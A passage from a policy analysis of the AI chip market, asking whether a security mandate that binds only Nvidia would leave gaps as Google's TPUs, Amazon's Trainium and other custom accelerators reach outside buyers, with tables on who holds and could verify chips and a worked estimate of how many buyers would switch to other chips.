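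Oracle (2026) announced in October that it will offer TPUs from 2027, which will make it the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so. Oracle will supply the power, cooling and data-centre networking, so it will have custody of the chips even if Google still owns them, which the announcement does not specify. One training run could then involve three companies, with Google as chip designer, Oracle as operator and Oracle's customer as developer.

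Google has also been approaching neoclouds. By July 2026 it had reached a deal with Fluidstack and was talking to Crusoe and CoreWeave, according to DonanımHaber's *Google, yapay zeka çiplerini ilk kez dış müşterilere açıyor*, which cites The Information. Google's joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone aims to have 500 megawatts of TPUs in the United States by 2027. Haranas reports a further agreement with Crux AI, an infrastructure company. *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) describes the campaign as a direct challenge to Nvidia. Nvidia-backed neoclouds have a reason to refuse, since SemiAnalysis expects them to have to choose between hosting TPUs and getting Nvidia's newest systems.

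Meta's case is less certain. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta now runs AI models in production on TPUs and, according to its headline, the chips are in Meta's data centres. But Meta also signed a large cloud deal with Google, so it may be renting some or all of them.

### Trainium outside Amazon

Amazon is at an earlier stage. It had historically turned down customers who wanted to buy its chips (The Indian Express, *Amazon explores selling Trainium AI chips*, June 2026). On an earnings call in October, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that outside sales of Trainium3 would begin in 2027 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, 2026). TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) puts the first shipments in late 2027.

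Amazon will initially sell complete systems, but its engineers are already testing Trainium in data centres that Amazon didn't build, with several kinds of networking equipment. A chip that works with more kinds of equipment is easier to sell and easier for a smuggler to use.

The table shows who holds the chips under each arrangement and who could check them.

| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | Who could verify them |
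|---|---|---|
| Google's own use of TPUs | Google | Google, or an outside auditor with the access described above |
| Anthropic's rented TPU v7 chips | Google | Google for number and location; Anthropic for the work |
| Anthropic's purchased TPU v7 chips | TeraWulf and Cipher, with Fluidstack working on site | The site companies for number and location; Anthropic for the work |
| Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Unclear | Whoever runs the sites; Anthropic for the work |
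| TPUs at Oracle from 2027 | Oracle | Oracle for number and location; its customers for the work |
| TPUs at neoclouds | The neocloud or its landlord | Either company for number and location; the neocloud's customers for the work |
| TPUs that Meta uses | Unclear | Google if Meta rents them; Meta if Google has delivered them |
| Trainium chips that Anthropic rents | Amazon | Amazon for number and location; Anthropic for the work |
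| Trainium systems sold from late 2027 | The customer or its data-centre operator | The customer or operator; Amazon only if the chips can report to it |

### How many custom chips will leave?

Nearly all TPUs and Trainium chips were still with their designers at the end of 2025, so the assumption behind an exemption was sound for the existing stock. That assumption is much less safe for chips made in 2027. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes an analyst, Nowak, who forecasts that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026, 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028.

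At one kilowatt or more per chip, 3.2 gigawatts would power at most 3.2 million TPUs, or up to 40% of the 8 to 9 million that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects Google to receive in 2027. The percentage is only a rough upper limit because the two forecasts come from different analysts and use different units. Google might also sell fewer. Ghoshal reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google's own needs for developing frontier AI come first.

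When a designer delivers its chips to other companies, smuggling becomes easier, but proof can become more credible. If a TPU moves from Google to a neocloud, more people can reach it and somebody may resell it. But the designer, the operator and the developer are then likely to be different companies, so each can contradict a false statement by another. Their statements still couldn't replace a meter, because only the developer would know what the chip had computed.

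### Where leaving out custom chips creates a gap

The table assumes a mandate that binds Nvidia but exempts all custom chips.

| Purpose | In-house | Rented | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping diversion | Small gap: no resale, and the designer knows where the chip is | Small gap: the chip stays put, though remote use needs its own rules | Growing gap: a buyer or site operator could pass the chip on |
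| Proving what a developer did | Large gap: the company would be verifying itself | Partial gap: bills limit how much computation was possible but don't show its purpose | Large gap: several companies could count the chips, but only the developer would know what they did |
| Enforcing limits on training | Large gap: the designer could train on its own unrestricted chips | Large gap: a customer could rent unrestricted chips | Large gap: a buyer could train on unrestricted chips |

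Exempting only in-house chips would avoid the gap in the top right of the table, but the exemption would be hard to apply while a chip is still being designed. The designer can't know then which individual chips will eventually leave the company, and a feature that depends on the silicon can't be added when they ship. Alphabet now holds an inventory of TPU systems it has not yet sold, according to Reuters. Amazon rents out Trainium3 through its own cloud and plans to sell the same model to outsiders in 2027.

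To address diversion, a workable rule would require the feature in every chip of a model that its designer might sell, but excuse the designer from routine location checks while the chips stay in its own buildings. Google and Amazon would still have to engineer the feature, and the checks would begin once they delivered chips to a buyer.

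## Would binding only Nvidia shift buyers to other chips, and will the number of designers keep growing?

If a law required only Nvidia to add a cheap feature, such as location software, few buyers would switch to other chips. A feature that slowed Nvidia's chips or delayed their delivery could drive away many more. Forecasts for 2027 show Nvidia losing share to Google and Amazon even without a mandate, so a rule on Nvidia alone would probably cover a smaller share of the market each year. But there is little sign yet that dozens of new designers will become large enough to matter to a regulator.

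### How a one-vendor rule could weaken itself

If a law required a security feature only in Nvidia's GPUs, buyers who disliked the feature or its added cost would have a reason to choose AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs instead. The rule wouldn't cover those chips, so its coverage would shrink as more buyers switched to avoid it.

The argument is strongest for smugglers, who would much rather have an untracked AMD chip than one that reports its location. But AMD doesn't make many. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*, AMD had 4.1% of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped from April to June 2026, compared with Nvidia's 62.5%. If smugglers had been taking 2% of Nvidia's shipments and wanted the same amount of computing power from AMD, they would need about 30% of AMD's shipments, which AMD would probably notice. Older Nvidia GPUs without location reporting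 would be easier to get.

Chinese chips are not much of an alternative outside China for now. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has postponed selling its accelerators abroad because it can't make enough for customers in China.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, because there seem to be no published estimates of what a mandate would cost per chip or of how strongly demand for AI chips responds to price. The lost coverage is

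*L* = *s* × *e* × *c* / *P*

where *s* is Nvidia's share of new computing power, *c* is the cost the rule adds to each chip and *P* is the chip's price. The demand response, *e*, is the percentage by which Nvidia's sales fall when its price rises by 1%. The formula assumes that Nvidia passes on the whole cost and that every lost sale goes to a chip outside the rule.

This example uses Nvidia's share of 62.5% and a price of $37,000, roughly that of a B200. If the feature costs $100 and *e* is 2, the price rises by 0.27% and sales fall by 0.54%, so coverage drops from 62.5% to about 62.2%. The table shows the loss in percentage points for other assumptions. The last row treats a chip that runs 5% slower as one that costs 5.3% more for the same work.

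| Cost of the feature | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 | *e* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 per chip | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| $100 per chip | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| $1,000 per chip | 1.7 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| Chip runs 5% slower | 3.3 | 6.6 | 16.4 |

Even without a mandate, Nvidia has been losing share in the accumulated stock of chips. Its share of the combined capacity of Nvidia and Google designs fell by four percentage points in 2024 and five in 2025. Its share of new shipments has not clearly declined. It was 61% in the third quarter of 2024, and Hindustan Times reports that it has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, in which a loss of 0.3 points would be too small to detect.

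Nvidia would lose five points from the mandate, about what it lost in the stock comparison in 2025, only if the feature cost about $1,500 per chip with *e* at 2, or $600 with *e* at 5. The mandate's effect would also be mostly a one-time drop, while the existing trend can continue year after year.

The size of the shift to other chips depends more on the feature's cost than on the demand response. The two count equally in the formula, but plausible costs vary by a factor of 100 or more, while the demand responses in the table vary only by a factor of five. Location software that Nvidia writes once and installs on millions of chips could cost less than $10 per chip. An extra security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure might cost hundreds of dollars and slow the chip.

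Small costs matter little because a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost, as Akimitsu (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*. A $100 feature is a tiny part of a GPU's price, and buyers also pay for servers, buildings and electricity, so the cost of their computing rises by less than 0.27%. Akimitsu, who studies supply chains for chips and minerals, concludes that losing an input altogether is the greater danger. Similarly, a mandate might drive away more customers if an auditor held up Nvidia's new generation of chips for three months than if the feature cost $1,000.

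Nvidia could also pay for a cheap feature itself. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, which summarises a report by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest, puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, or about $27,750 on a $37,000 chip. Absorbing a $100 cost would take less than 0.4% of that margin, and buyers would face no price rise.

The closest real evidence involves export rules. On 1 December 2026 the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000 GPUs, or about 5.5%. 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, a Taiwanese news report, attributes the cut to the new American export rules and the growing use of custom chips by Google and other large customers. The cut doesn't show how many buyers would leave Nvidia to avoid a security feature, because the export rules block some sales outright and also apply to other designers' advanced chips. The DIGITIMES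 analyst, Stella Weng, expected no effect before 2027, because Nvidia could sell the same GPUs to other customers who were still waiting for them.

Nvidia requires some foreign neoclouds to install Fleet Intelligence, which could provide better evidence. If those neoclouds began buying more AMD GPUs or TPUs while similar American neoclouds didn't, that would strengthen the argument that binding only Nvidia shifts buyers to other chips.

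### What keeps buyers with Nvidia

Buyers already have much larger financial reasons to leave Nvidia than a $100 feature would give them. Google claims that a TPU v7 costs it about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200 server, according to Tom's Hardware, and Microsoft claims that its Maia 200 gives 30% more performance per dollar than the best other hardware it has. Both companies want their chips to look good, and an outside customer wouldn't get Google's internal price. Yet Nvidia still supplies more than three-fifths of new computing power, so something other than price must be keeping many buyers there.

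Part of the reason is that developers have written years of code for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. AMD has a rival platform, ROCm, and a tool that helps translate CUDA code, but AMD says the two platforms' tools "are not directly interchangeable". Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times, says that moving AI work away from Nvidia is slow and costly and that TPUs can't replace GPUs for everything.

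This obstacle may be shrinking quickly. Cembalest cites one AI developer who needed six to twelve months to get a model running on AMD GPUs in 2025 but three days in 2026, because newer AI models did much of the engineering. He also cites tests in which AMD's and Google's chips did well against Nvidia's at inference. One developer's experience is weak evidence, and training a frontier model on unfamiliar hardware is harder than running a finished one. But if switching takes days, the higher values of *e* in the table become more realistic.

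Designing a custom chip takes longer. Google has been developing TPUs with Broadcom since 2014. Microsoft's first attempt, the Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale, reportedly because Microsoft had designed it more for image processing than for generative AI. OpenAI's Jalapeño is an exception, as it took nine months. *Beyond Nvidia* (Kumari, 2026) adds that a custom chip isn't automatically cheaper, since its designer has to pay for development, software, faulty chips and compatible data-centre systems.

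If a new accelerator costs $500 million to develop and saves $5,000 per chip, the designer must use 100,000 chips to recover the development cost. Avoiding a mandated $100 feature on that many chips would save only $10 million, so no company would start a chip programme just to escape the mandate.

Supply shortages may prevent buyers from switching to other chips. Akimitsu reports that TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that accelerators need and that three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) lists further shortages in glass fibre, circuit boards and the substrates beneath the chips. In *Data Center AI Chips Could Change the Winners*, Castellano (2026) estimates that doubling the number of custom chips and giving them more memory could raise demand for high-bandwidth memory by about 20%.

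While supplies are this short, a rule that binds only Nvidia can't change much about who gets chips. A customer who turned down an Nvidia GPU would have to wait for another designer's chips, and another customer would buy the GPU. Over several years, though, Nvidia might reserve less packaging and memory, and its rivals could use what it no longer reserved.

TPUs also need data centres that will house them. Many of the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave, run only Nvidia's chips, according to The Business Times' *Google, Blackstone cloud venture faces delays at data centre sites*. Google's venture with Blackstone would offer an alternative, but one of its sites is shrinking and another lacked the right electrical transformers. The venture says it is still on track for 2027.

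Financing terms may sway buyers more than a mandate would. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases TPUs, while Nvidia has said it would cover up to 25% of such a deal. A better guarantee that lowered the interest rate by one percentage point would save up to $350 million a year on $35 billion. By comparison, adding a mandated feature that costs $100 per chip to a million chips would cost $100 million once.

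### What a rule based on performance changes

A law can remove most of the incentive to switch by binding every designer whose chips exceed a performance threshold, because a buyer who left Nvidia for AMD would then get a chip with the same required feature. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, takes this approach. The concern that buyers would switch among the large American designers therefore applies to a private arrangement with Nvidia, or to a law that names only Nvidia, but not to this bill.

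The same duty would still cost small designers more per chip, because they spread the fixed costs over fewer chips. A rule that bound every designer could therefore shift a little demand towards Nvidia.

Buyers could still avoid the mandate by buying chips just below the threshold, older chips without the feature or, if Huawei returns to foreign markets, Chinese chips. Weaker chips are a poor substitute when training a large model, because the developer needs more of them and more equipment to connect them, but they would be good enough for a lot of inference.

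### Nvidia inside other companies' systems

Nvidia is also trying to earn money from buyers who move to custom chips. Like Marvell, MediaTek will adopt NVLink Fusion, the platform for building custom systems around Nvidia's links, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*. Nvidia is buying $3.5 billion of MediaTek's convertible bonds, which are debt that the holder can exchange for shares.

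Network World's *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI* points out that the arrangement also ties customers to Nvidia, since NVLink Fusion won't connect to AMD's processors. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion*, customers can attach their own central processors to Nvidia's GPUs, or their own accelerators to systems with Nvidia's central processors and links. In both cases Nvidia still sells part of the system. ServerNews' *d-Matrix присоединилась к альянсу NVLink Fusion* (2026) reports that the start-up d-Matrix has also joined the NVLink Fusion alliance.

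One project shows how combining different designers' chips in one system could affect a mandate. On 8 November 2026, Nvidia announced that the South Korean chip designer Rebellions would connect its R200 accelerators through NVLink Fusion and build them into Nvidia's rack design. SK Telecom plans to use the systems, the first of which should be ready in 2028. Nvidia's GPUs would process a user's input, and the R200 chips would generate the answer.

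A location check on the GPUs would also show roughly where the R200 chips were, provided nobody moved them to another rack. But a meter on the GPUs would miss all the work of generating answers. NVLink Fusion could therefore extend a location rule on Nvidia to some other designers' chips, but it would help much less with a rule about proof. It would not extend either rule to chips that use other links, and there is no sign that Google plans to connect its TPUs with Nvidia's link.

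### New designers and abandoned projects

News reports often mix chips that fill data centres with chips that are only planned. The table separates the two as of December 2026 and leaves out many small start-ups.

| Stage | Designers |
|---|---|
| Volume production | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei, Meta; Cambricon on a smaller scale |
| In use, with little public information about volumes | Microsoft (Maia 200), OpenAI (Jalapeño) |
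| Dated plans from a newcomer to large systems | Rebellions (R200 systems in 2028) |
| Confirmed Broadcom customers, with no known large deployment of their own accelerators | ByteDance, Fujitsu |
| Possible future designers, according to press reports or analysts | Anthropic, Apple, Arm with its owner SoftBank |
| Closed | Tesla's Dojo |

Many of the newly announced chips come from companies that already design their own. Microsoft plans to deploy its next chip, the Maia 300, on a large scale in 2027 and expects its Maia systems to become the main platform for running AI in its products. Meta aims to release a new MTIA chip about every six months. OpenAI is the only new designer that has recently deployed an accelerator with a chance of reaching a large share. It is still looking for places to put the chips. According to a headline in The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*,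 it is in talks about a data centre owned by SB Energy.

The evidence that Anthropic is developing custom chips is weaker. Network World names it among the companies doing so but identifies no chip or date. Tom's Hardware says only that analysts see Apple and Arm as potential Broadcom customers.

Chip projects also fail, even at rich companies. Tesla spent years on Dojo, a training system built around its own 50-billion-transistor chip, and disbanded the team in August 2025. About 20 of the engineers left to found DensityAI, so the end of Dojo may have led to another chip programme.

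Tesla has also cancelled its AI4.5 chip after trouble with memory bandwidth, Arora reports in *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory issues*. That chip was for cars, so it wouldn't have counted as an AI accelerator here. Tesla still plans to make the AI5 and AI6, which it reportedly intended mainly for robots. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has said the AI5 will be among the highest-volume AI chips ever, with full production in 2027. But he has an interest in talking up Tesla's products, and the volume would matter to a data-centre mandate only if Tesla used the chips in data centres.

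Meta reportedly asked Samsung in 2026 to suspend work on a custom chip, for reasons that are unclear (Farooqui, 2026, *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung*). Meta already makes its own accelerators with Broadcom, so the suspension doesn't change the number of designers.

Start-ups have made little progress against Nvidia. Air Street Press, which belongs to an investment firm, counts 242 citations of Cerebras chips in AI research for 2026, compared with about 49,000 for Nvidia. Citations of chips from the older start-ups Graphcore and Habana have fallen to 40 and 24. Air Street Press concludes that start-up chips are settling into niches, such as very fast responses, while Nvidia keeps most general work. Citations are a poor measure of sales, but these counts give no sign that a start-up is about to become as major a chip designer as Google.

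### Forecasts for 2027 and later

DIGITIMES sells market research, so it has less at stake than a chipmaker. In October 2026 it predicted that shipments of high-end accelerators would rise by 64.5% in 2027, to about 26 million, and that custom chips would outnumber GPUs for the first time. Nvidia would ship 9.1 million and Google 8 million. In December it lowered its forecast of Nvidia's share from 35.1% to 33.1%. The same figures imply that Nvidia had about 49% in 2026, so it would lose nearly 16 points in a year.

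These are shares of chips, and Nvidia's are more powerful than most. Its 49% of chips in 2026 and 62.5% of computing power that spring suggest that an average Nvidia chip has about 1.75 times the computing power of an average rival. If that ratio stayed the same in 2027, Nvidia's 33.1% of chips would provide about 46% of computing power. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources that cover different periods and may count different chips. Even so, a mandate on Nvidia alone would lose far more coverage from the fall in Nvidia's share than a $100 feature could cause by sending buyers to other chips.

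Cembalest likewise says Nvidia's share of the leading AI developers' agreements for future computing capacity has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. His employer, JPMorgan, advises investors and may do business with the companies involved. The agreements also cover planned capacity, some of which may arrive late or never.

Broadcom's Hock Tan has told investors he can see the company taking in more than $100 billion from AI chips in 2027. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, but Broadcom had a $73 billion backlog of AI orders to support it. Even $100 billion a year would be less than the $108 billion in revenue that Nvidia forecast for a single quarter of 2026, though revenue exaggerates Nvidia's lead in computing power.

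Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's claim that Google could overtake Nvidia that year and might need Intel's factories to do it. Shilov adds that this wouldn't necessarily be a problem for Nvidia. If Google did use Intel's factories, that would complicate any plan to check new chips only at TSMC.

In Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026), the historian Chris Miller said Nvidia's market share could fall further because Jensen Huang had left and the company's largest customers were developing rival chips. The board reinstated Huang a few days later, so only the second reason still holds.

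### Larger rivals or a longer list?

A ten-point fall in Nvidia's market share could leave a mandate's coverage unchanged or reduce it by ten points, depending on which companies gain the share. If Google gains all of it, a mandate that binds both companies covers as much as before. But if a hundred new designers gain a tenth of a point each, the regulator would need a hundred more agreements and audits to restore the lost coverage.

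The forecasts for 2027 look much more like the first case. Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which DIGITIMES expects to ship more than 3 million accelerators, would together have over three-quarters of all chips. GPUs from other companies would make up about 6%. If most of those were AMD's, four designers would have more than 80%. Custom chips from Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and others would make up the remaining 16% or so. If four companies split that share equally, the mandate would have to bind six designers to cover 90% of chips.

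In the third quarter of 2025, by the same measure, it took three designers to cover 80% of chips and four to cover 90%. The list would grow by one or two designers. Computing power would probably remain more concentrated than chip numbers if Nvidia's chips stayed more powerful.

The shortages make this outcome more likely. Yao Chia-yang, another DIGITIMES analyst, says Google is large enough to reserve manufacturing, packaging and substrate capacity through Broadcom and MediaTek, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each face problems with design or supply. A newcomer would find it even harder to get chips designed and made.

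Design partners and NVLink Fusion let a small company buy much of what it once had to develop, and AI models that can move software between chips in days would remove another obstacle. If packaging and memory also became plentiful, many more companies might try to design AI chips. But most would start too small to affect the mandate's coverage much.
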